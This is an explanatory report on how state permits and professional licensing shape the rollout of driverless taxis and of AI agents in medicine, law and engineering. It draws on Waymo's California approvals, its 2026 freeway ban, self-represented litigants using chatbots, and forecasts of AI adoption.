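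California let driverless cars onto its roads without a way to ticket them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they had no driver to cite. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

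### California's series of permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Waymo collected its permissions from the two agencies over nine years:

| What Waymo could do | Agency | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | DMV | 2014 |
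| Test without a driver | DMV | October 2018 |
| Carry passengers free, with a safety driver | CPUC | July 2019 |
| Run a commercial service, with a safety driver | DMV | September 2021 |
| Charge for rides with a safety driver | CPUC | February 2022 |
| Run a commercial service without a driver | DMV | November 2022 |
| Carry passengers free, without a driver | CPUC | November 2022 |
| Charge for rides without a driver | CPUC | August 2023 |

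The DMV's permit for commercial service is called a deployment permit. To get one, a company had to describe the conditions its cars could handle, certify that it had tested them, prepare a plan for police and firefighters, and show $5 million in insurance or a bond, according to the California DMV (2021).

Before Waymo could ask to charge for driverless rides, it had to operate at least one representative car for 30 days under its deployment permit. It also had to submit a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car and contact the company during a trip. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the commission checked whether the application was complete and the plan reasonable, and left assessment of the driving itself to the DMV.

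### Arizona, Texas and New York

Arizona requires much less. A company files a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that its cars can obey traffic law and will stop safely if the system fails. It doesn't have to wait for approval. To charge passengers, Waymo also needed an ordinary ride-hailing permit, which it got in January 2018, less than two weeks after applying. That March, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended Uber's tests.

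Texas required no state authorization for driverless cars until May 28, 2026. A company now has to confirm that its cars meet a list of conditions, including insurance and a recording device, and that it has given the state a plan for emergency crews. The state "shall approve" any application that meets the requirements. The authorization is free and doesn't expire, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Texas cities may not add their own rules.

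New York has not allowed driverless taxi services. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars, but only with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless taxi services outside the city. She dropped the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

### How much of the time went on approvals?

Waymo has asked California five times for permission to charge fares, once for rides with a safety driver and four times for rides without one. The dates come from the CPUC's *Drivered Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Program* (2022) and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

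| Paid service | Applied | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, San Francisco area | November 11, 2021 | February 28, 2022 | 3.6 |
| Driverless, San Francisco area | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 7.9 |
| Driverless, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 1.4 |
| Driverless, San José and nearby areas | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 1.8 |
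| Driverless, more of the state, including San Diego, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 6.5 |

Waymo could start charging passengers as soon as it had each approval, so the last column shows the shortest possible time from application to paid service. It leaves out the DMV's review, which comes first.

The first driverless request needed a vote by the commissioners, while staff could approve later ones. In 2026, however, staff took more than three months to ask Waymo for details about unaccompanied children and disruptions to its service. Waymo answered in 14 days, and staff took another three months to decide. Waymo also caused some delay by applying 68 days after the DMV's approval, when it had applied within nine days for each of its two earlier expansions.

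Local opponents had little effect on these dates. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolleys, and the city's taxi committee warned of lost jobs. CPUC staff ruled that neither protest was valid, because the commission had already refused to give cities a veto and the DMV handles safety on the road. Waymo also had 29 letters of support, including letters from groups for blind people and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. California's procedure kept competitors from delaying Waymo, but it also gave San Diego no say over a reasonable concern about its trolleys.

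#### Engineering

Waymo had hardly any approvals to wait for in Phoenix, so its timeline there gives a rough idea of how long the engineering took. It began driverless tests there in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), and opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

Waymo received a driverless testing permit in 2018 but didn't carry its own employees in San Francisco without a safety driver until March 2022. About 16 months later, it was allowed to charge the public for driverless rides. Waiting for approvals can explain much of those 16 months, but little of the delay between 2018 and 2022. California's rules may still have slowed Waymo indirectly by giving it a reason to concentrate on Phoenix first.

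Waymo also left some of its permissions unused. Its California permits covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, but it did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

#### Building the fleet

In Los Angeles, the CPUC took six weeks to approve paid driverless rides in 2024, and Waymo took another eight months to open the service to everyone.

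Texas shows the same limit more clearly. When its new rules took effect in May 2026, Waymo had 577 driverless vehicles registered in the state and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla had launched its service there almost a year earlier. Neither company had needed state authorization for these cars before the rules took effect, so something other than permits limited their fleets. Both companies had to build and maintain the cars, and Tesla may also have doubted that its software was ready.

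### How California withdraws permission

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. It kept that permission for 75 days. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

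The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists Cruise's three permits as suspended.

#### Waymo's freeway ban

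On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety."

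Waymo said the incidents in California involved no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, although the California DMV has no authority there. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported that its cars kept running on city streets.

This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. It had stopped in May after similar incidents in construction zones, issued a recall in June to fix the software, and restarted in Phoenix on July 29. The DMV had already imposed restrictions, which evidently didn't solve the problem. The new ban lasts until Waymo shows that its fixes work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

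The California DMV's April 2026 rules let it act more precisely than it had against Cruise. It can limit a company's locations, speeds, weather conditions or number of cars, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It could, for example, bar a company's cars from freeways instead of stopping the whole service or doing nothing.

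Texas would have struggled to act within six days. Its department must first find that a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. It must then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company misses that deadline, it can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the hearing isn't held within 60 days of the department's final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back. The department may, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

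### Did good safety data speed up approvals?

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is estimated from police crash records in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for unreported crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

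The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a similar advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but two separate analyses found large reductions.

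Little evidence suggests that this record made California approve Waymo's requests faster. The CPUC took under two months in 2024 and 2025 but more than six in 2026, when Waymo had the most data. Four driverless requests are too few to show a trend, but crash data also had little chance to speed up approval, because the commission was reviewing the passenger plan and its questions in 2026 were unrelated to crash rates. Good data may have mattered more at the DMV, which must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

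Meeting the DMV's mileage requirement is weak evidence that a driverless car is safe. Since April 2026, a company has had to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before applying for commercial service. If Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is right, a car that drove only as well as a person would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the written safety case it also requires from the company.

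Waymo's overall record did not prevent the freeway ban either. Waymo had driven most of its miles on city streets, because it had offered the public freeway rides for only part of the previous year. Its average could easily be excellent even if its cars had a problem with freeway construction zones. The DMV was right not to wait for a crash, since a car among road workers can kill someone the first time something goes wrong.

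The record hasn't persuaded New York's legislators either. They could see the same figures as officials in Texas, so the two states differ mostly because of politics.

### What carries over to professional work?

A legislature could model laws for AI agents on the operator laws, and a licensing board could copy California's targeted restrictions. The board might, for example, stop an agent from renewing blood thinners but let it renew allergy tablets. California's move from tests with safety drivers to driverless tests resembles Utah's prescription pilots, which start with a doctor checking every case.

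But mistakes on the road are much easier to spot than bad professional advice. Another driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280, and the clip spread widely. A state that wants to react to an AI agent's errors within days would have to require companies to report them and share their logs.

Waymo also had to buy cars, equip them and start service in one area after another, so an eight-month wait was a small part of the total time. A prescribing agent needs no fleet, so the same eight months might be most of the delay, and the company might have replaced the model before the review ended.

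On the other hand, Waymo's slow growth gave regulators years to find problems while it had relatively few cars. A state could recreate some of that protection by limiting how many patients an agent may treat at first, as the Cicero Institute's model bill allows.

Finally, a state can keep driverless taxis out far more easily than it can keep out software. The police would notice if Waymo picked up passengers in Manhattan, but anyone there can already ask a chatbot in private whether to stop taking a drug.

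## Will licensing slow capable agents, or will they go around it?

Both are already happening. Licensing has hardly slowed AI advice to the public, but it still slows acts that a pharmacy, a court or some other institution must accept. For example, a chatbot can advise someone in Manhattan about a drug, but it can't get a pharmacy there to fill a prescription.

### What a mandatory human step costs

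Suppose the law requires a person to do part of a job and AI does everything else. If the human part took a share s of the original time, and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence.

| Share a person must do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
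|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a person must do 10% of a job and AI does the rest 100 times faster than a person would, the whole job gets done 9.2 times faster. Making the AI 1,000 times faster than a person raises that only to 9.9. Keeping the AI at 100 times but cutting the human share to 2% raises it to 34. Once AI is fast, a company therefore gains more by persuading a regulator to shrink the human step than by improving its model.

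Even if a state required doctors to keep doing a tenth of their current work, each could treat nine times as many patients, which would still be an enormous gain. The requirement would limit what AI can do for medicine, but it would not come close to blocking it.

In practice, the human share is often much larger than 10%, and the law is only one reason. In a 2025 article on why AI hasn't replaced radiologists, Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI read every image 100 times faster and nothing else changed, radiologists would work only 1.6 times faster overall, even with no licensing rule.

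The formula also leaves out waiting time. Suppose a ten-hour job now takes one hour of a lawyer's time and about five minutes of an AI agent's. If the agent's draft sits unopened for two days, the client waits at least that long. Hiring more lawyers would shorten the wait, but a faster agent would save only about five minutes at most.

### Fifty states, small offices and cautious payers

Dealing with each state separately also takes time. Utah, which has gone furthest with AI prescribing, has about 1% of the US population. The five largest states have about 37%, so a company can build a big business without all fifty, but it does need some large states that have been less welcoming. AI agents have nothing like the interstate compact that partly solved this problem for doctors. That compact began issuing licenses in 2017 and now has more than 40 member states. It speeds up licensing, but doctors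 still need a separate license for each state.

Regulators' offices are small too. Utah's AI office, for example, recently had about eight new proposals to assess for each of its five staff.

Professionals may also limit their use of agents because they fear being sued. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which a doctor can face blame both for following bad advice from AI and for ignoring good advice. They attribute the near-total human oversight of health care agents to safety, regulation and liability together, so we can't tell from their interviews how much licensing contributes. A hospital might keep a doctor in charge of every decision even if the law didn't require it.

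Health insurers add another obstacle. Medicare generally pays for a visit only if a doctor or another recognized practitioner provides it. One exception is software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The FDA authorized the first such product in 2018, and a billing code for it took effect in 2021. Yet Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this use in a large database of US insurance claims through mid-2023. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, so approval and a way to get paid were not enough for quick adoption.

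Insurance coverage matters less if the service is cheap. Doctronic's renewals and Nolla's acne care cost less than many insured patients pay toward a doctor's visit. Medicare also planned to start a program in July 2026 that pays providers for using technology to improve patients' chronic conditions, instead of paying for each visit. Participating providers still need a physician as clinical director.

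### Ways around a license

#### Selling advice as information

The simplest way around a license is to answer the public's questions and call the answers information. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Many of their questions were presumably about diet and exercise, but even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of people asking about their own symptoms or medicines.

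Escher and colleagues argue that AI companies are in effect redrawing the boundary of legal practice through internal decisions about what their models may answer. No court or bar authority approved the change. Users have little protection against bad advice. A nonlawyer generally can't be sued for legal malpractice. Escher and colleagues also cite research that found people often don't check a chatbot's legal answers, or check them by asking another chatbot.

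#### Acting for oneself

People may usually represent themselves in court, so they can legally file a complaint that a chatbot wrote if they sign it. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models how cheaper drafting affects whether people hire a lawyer, go to court without one or give up.

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 70% of the time, while someone acting alone spends $1,000 worth of effort on drafting and wins 40% of the time. Acting alone is the best choice for claims worth between $2,500 and about $13,300. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $200, that range widens to between $500 and $16,000. The wider range adds people with smaller claims who would have given up and people with larger claims who would have hired a lawyer.

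Court records fit this account. In the 89 federal districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, but was 16.8% in the year to September 2025. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts to rule out changes that affected whole districts. Relative to those petitions, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier trend.

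Prisoners are an awkward comparison group because more than 90% of them already had no lawyer, so that share could not rise much. But the researchers also find the increase when they measure it in odds, which reduces this problem. The increase was largest where people have to write their own complaint. The share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% in 2010 to 2022 to 38% in 2025. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form.

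In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) tested free-form complaints from people without lawyers for signs of AI drafting. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a large group of cases under other federal statutes. After he adjusted for how often the test flagged complaints written before ChatGPT, about 13.9% of later ones appeared to involve AI. This figure probably understates AI's role, since someone can use a chatbot to plan a case and then write the complaint in their own words.

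The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win. Weaker cases may explain part of these results, but chatbots seem to be more reliable for helping people sue than for helping them get a remedy.

Lawyers haven't obviously lost work as a result. Zhang and colleagues found that American households' spending on legal services in 2025, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its pre-pandemic trend. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs with lawyers filed slightly fewer cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, but part of that decline had started earlier. So far, most of the new self-represented cases seem to be additional cases rather than ones taken from lawyers.

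#### Doing the work inside a company

A company may also do a lot of professional work for itself. Many states exempt engineers from licensing when they design products for their own employer, so a manufacturer could use an AI agent for the same work without having a licensed engineer seal the drawings. A business can also draft its own contracts. But in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the Supreme Court confirmed that a corporation must appear in federal court through a lawyer.

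AI doesn't necessarily make companies bring work in-house, because it can make outside firms cheaper too. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a company brings work in-house if its yearly volume exceeds F/(p − c), where F is the fixed yearly cost of the necessary staff and systems, p is the outside price per task, and c is the inside cost per task. Suppose F is $200,000, an outside firm charges $1,000 per contract, and the company can do the same work for $200. The company would then bring the work in-house if it had more than 250 contracts a year. If AI halves the fixed cost, that threshold falls to 125, but if AI instead cuts the outside price to $600, it rises to 500.

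Employment data show no rush to move legal work in-house yet. The share of privately employed lawyers who worked outside law firms and other legal services companies rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. But these figures predate the most capable agents, and a company whose lawyers use AI may handle more work in-house without hiring anyone.

Zhang and colleagues offer reliability as one explanation. In an October 2026 test of AI agents on complex legal tasks, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Zhang and both colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes legal AI tests but did not produce this one.

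#### Thin sign-off

A company can keep a licensee in the process but have her do almost nothing, and it has an incentive to, because the time she spends limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose a renewal visit used to take a doctor 15 minutes, and AI does everything except the final check 100 times faster. The visit becomes 4.8 times faster if she spends three minutes on the check, and 50 times faster if she spends nine seconds.

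Ordinary medicine already tolerates doctors approving some orders without examining the patient. Quest Diagnostics, for example, sells lab tests directly to consumers, and a doctor in an outside network approves the orders. That is a reasonable shortcut for a cholesterol test. But a jury convicted executives of Done, the online ADHD company, who took the shortcut much further with stimulants.

#### Splitting the job

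A company can also split a job so that licensed professionals do only the part the law reserves for them. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer hired to sort documents for a lawsuit claimed overtime pay, which lawyers practicing law don't get. He said he had only looked for preset search terms and put the documents into categories. A federal appeals court let his case continue, noting that both sides agreed that someone doing work a machine could do entirely by itself is not practicing law.

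Taken literally, the ruling would narrow what counts as practicing law every time AI improved, until little was left. It isn't binding precedent and concerned a very mechanical task, so a court is unlikely to extend it to a chatbot that picks a legal strategy. But companies can use it to argue that routine steps, such as sorting evidence or checking forms, aren't reserved for lawyers.

#### Choosing a friendlier place

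AI companies can start in states or countries with looser rules, as Doctronic did in Utah. In 2025, the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened a trial clinic in Saudi Arabia where an AI system diagnoses patients and proposes treatment, but a doctor still approves each treatment plan.

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) estimates that licensing covers about 14% of workers in Denmark but more than 40% in India and South Africa. Across 44 countries, licensing is more common where incomes are lower. Companies therefore can't assume that a poorer country with few doctors will have fewer rules, although it may enforce them less.

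This route is much less useful for serving patients at home. American states usually apply their medical licensing laws according to where the patient is, regardless of where the company's computers are, so a Utah waiver doesn't cover a patient in Nevada.

#### Changing the law after users arrive

Rules change to accommodate new technology less often than the examples of Uber and legal software in Texas suggest. Uber grew before regulators wrote rules for it, and Texas legalized legal software within months of a court ban. But Thornton and Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which an American state had stopped licensing an occupation. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues) traces licensing laws from 1870 to 2020 and finds that a state was more likely to license an occupation after its members had founded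 a state association, which doctors and lawyers already have everywhere.

An AI company needs only an exception to medical licensing rules, and states grant exceptions more readily than they abolish licensing. More than half of states now let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, for instance, though that change took decades.

### Do licensed workers use AI less?

If licensing slowed AI much inside the professions, licensed workers should use it less than others with similar tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data. It surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, marked the ones they did, and then marked the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

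The researchers compared the answers with predictions based on how much a model like GPT-4 could speed up each task:

| Task or occupation | Workers using AI | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Evaluating patients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Researching the law | 50.1% | 27.8% |
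| Special education teachers (any use at work) | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks (any use at work) | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Licensing alone doesn't seem to explain the gaps between predicted and actual AI use. It could account for the low use in the medical rows, and Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may hold back such uses. But receptionists, who don't need a license, fall even further below the prediction. Public school teachers do need one, yet special education teachers use AI far more than predicted. Personal financial advisers, who work under heavy regulation, have one of the highest rates in the survey, at 79.7%.

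Whether workers use AI seems to depend more on the type of task than on whether they have a license. Lawyers can use AI for research without letting it decide anything, while prescribing is itself the decision. Workers' habits also matter, since the task alone explains about 11% of the variation in AI use, but the task and the individual worker together explain 44%.

Other data are also inconclusive. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* divides each occupation's share of AI use by its share of employment. The ratio was only 0.2 for health practitioners, but it was also 0.2 for business operations specialists, most of whom need no license. For writers and media professionals, it was 12.

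*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures the use of agents through configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It finds a lot of use in the work of management analysts and little in the work of oral surgeons and podiatrists. Oral surgeons would presumably score low even without licensing laws, since they work with their hands and seldom post code.

Licensing can also protect professionals' jobs without affecting how much they use AI. *Licensure as a Credential* (Blair and Chung, 2024) found that licensing reduced job losses by roughly one percentage point in both the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession. Neither recession involved software that could do the work, so the effect may not hold for AI. But a lawyer could use AI for most of her research and still keep her job because the AI isn't licensed to appear in court.

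### Where an institution has to accept the work

As Lovén points out, people still need a license to prescribe, appear in court for someone else or approve a bridge. In each case, an outside institution checks who is responsible before the work takes effect. Licensing rules bind most firmly at these checks, though some are much stricter than others.

#### Pharmacies

A pharmacy is the strictest of the three, since it risks its license if it knowingly fills an order from anyone but an authorized prescriber. Acting for oneself doesn't help, because patients can't write their own prescriptions. The main legal way around this is to change which drugs need a prescriber. In December 2024, the FDA finalized a rule that lets a company sell some drugs without a prescription if the buyer first meets an extra condition, such as passing a screening questionnaire in an app.

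AstraZeneca had already tested such an app for its cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. In a trial with about 1,200 people, the app's decision on whether someone could take the drug matched a clinician's about 91% of the time. Doctronic's AI agreed with its doctors at a similar rate. But the legal result for the app would be very different, because no doctor's name would have to appear on anything.

People can also bypass pharmacies illegally. In late 2024, the FDA warned several websites that were selling weight-loss drugs labeled "for research use only." A buyer can ask a chatbot how to dose them. The acceptance point works only for people who use the legitimate supply chain, and stricter rules at that point could push some patients out of the legitimate supply chain.

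#### Courts

Courts are much stricter about who speaks at a hearing than about who wrote the papers. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeal, played a video of a man making his argument. When one of the judges asked whether the man was his lawyer, Dewald said he had generated him with AI, and she had the video turned off within seconds. The court then let Dewald argue the case himself. In 2023, DoNotPay dropped a plan to feed a defendant lines through an earpiece in traffic court after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with jail.

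Court staff don't stop self-represented litigants from filing briefs written by AI, and judges still have to read them. Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 6,423 new federal cases per quarter from plaintiffs without lawyers after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before.

#### City building departments

Cities usually require a licensed professional's seal on plans for large buildings, but often not for small ones. California lets anyone design a wood-frame house of up to two stories, as long as it follows conventional construction methods. An AI agent's plans for such a house could therefore reach the building department with no architect involved. The city would still check them, and an official could demand an engineer's calculations for anything unusual.

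Permitting offices have also started to use AI. After the January 2025 wildfires, Los Angeles offered Archistar's AI software to people rebuilding their homes, so they could check their plans against the building code before applying for a permit. City staff still make the final decision.

AI help with preparing applications may become as important as the licensing rules. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45.5% of workers whose job includes obtaining formal documents or authorizations used AI for that task, while the predicted share was 9.3%. If applicants can prepare paperwork faster but officials can't process it faster, everyone waits longer, including people who hired a professional.

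### How the forecasts have held up

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting delay. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations and regulators will insist on evidence of safety first.

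Their forecast fits hospitals and prescribing well so far, and it fits much of the workplace data. Although 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026, Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow." No more than 70% of workers used AI for any one task, and users' average time with AI at work had not increased since late 2024.

The forecast fits the public's behavior less well. People began asking chatbots about dangerous decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about chest pain, without waiting for a regulator or a hospital. The rise in self-representation took about two years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that asking for advice changes less than reorganizing a hospital does, and the poor results of AI-flagged complaints support them.

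#### Bottlenecks

Some economists expect delay for a more general reason. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. The speed-up formula is a simple version of this idea. Their argument applies even without regulation, but a rule that reserves a task for people creates this kind of bottleneck.

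Models of AI and growth often leave out licensing rules. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of how AI automation might affect the economy, includes the difficulty of combining automated and human tasks, but not rules that stop AI from doing certain occupations' work. It lists such rules among possible later additions. Because it omits them, its forecasts probably overstate how quickly AI would affect medicine or law, unless the rules change.

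Bottlenecks also affect prices. Lovén expects professional fees to stay tied to the number of license holders while the cost of the work collapses, which would leave license holders with profits that the public resents. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest US law firms grew by 13% in 2025, while a sample of 50 of them billed only 0.1% more hours. This seems to fit Lovén's prediction, but licensing alone can't explain it, because cheaper firms have licensed lawyers too and demand for their work grew faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients moved simpler work to the cheaper firms and left the expensive ones with matters on which clients care less about price.

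#### Will the rules give way?

Other forecasters expect governments to remove the obstacles once AI becomes valuable enough. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US government, partly out of fear of China, creates special economic zones where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. In a 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered regulation alone unlikely to stop AI automation, although they left open how strongly governments would react.

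By December 2026, some states had waived rules for AI while others had restricted AI therapy, and Congress had declined to override state AI laws. Competition with China is not clearly a reason to loosen prescribing rules, because China bans automatic prescriptions.

No one has repealed the rules on advice, but they mostly don't restrain general chatbots because regulators rarely enforce them against these systems. That could change if OpenAI loses the *Nippon Life* case. Rules that apply where professional work is accepted, such as at a pharmacy, are a better test of these forecasts because a pharmacy can't simply ignore them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already provides for ending the requirement that a doctor approve prescription renewals in advance, but in early November a doctor was still approving every one.
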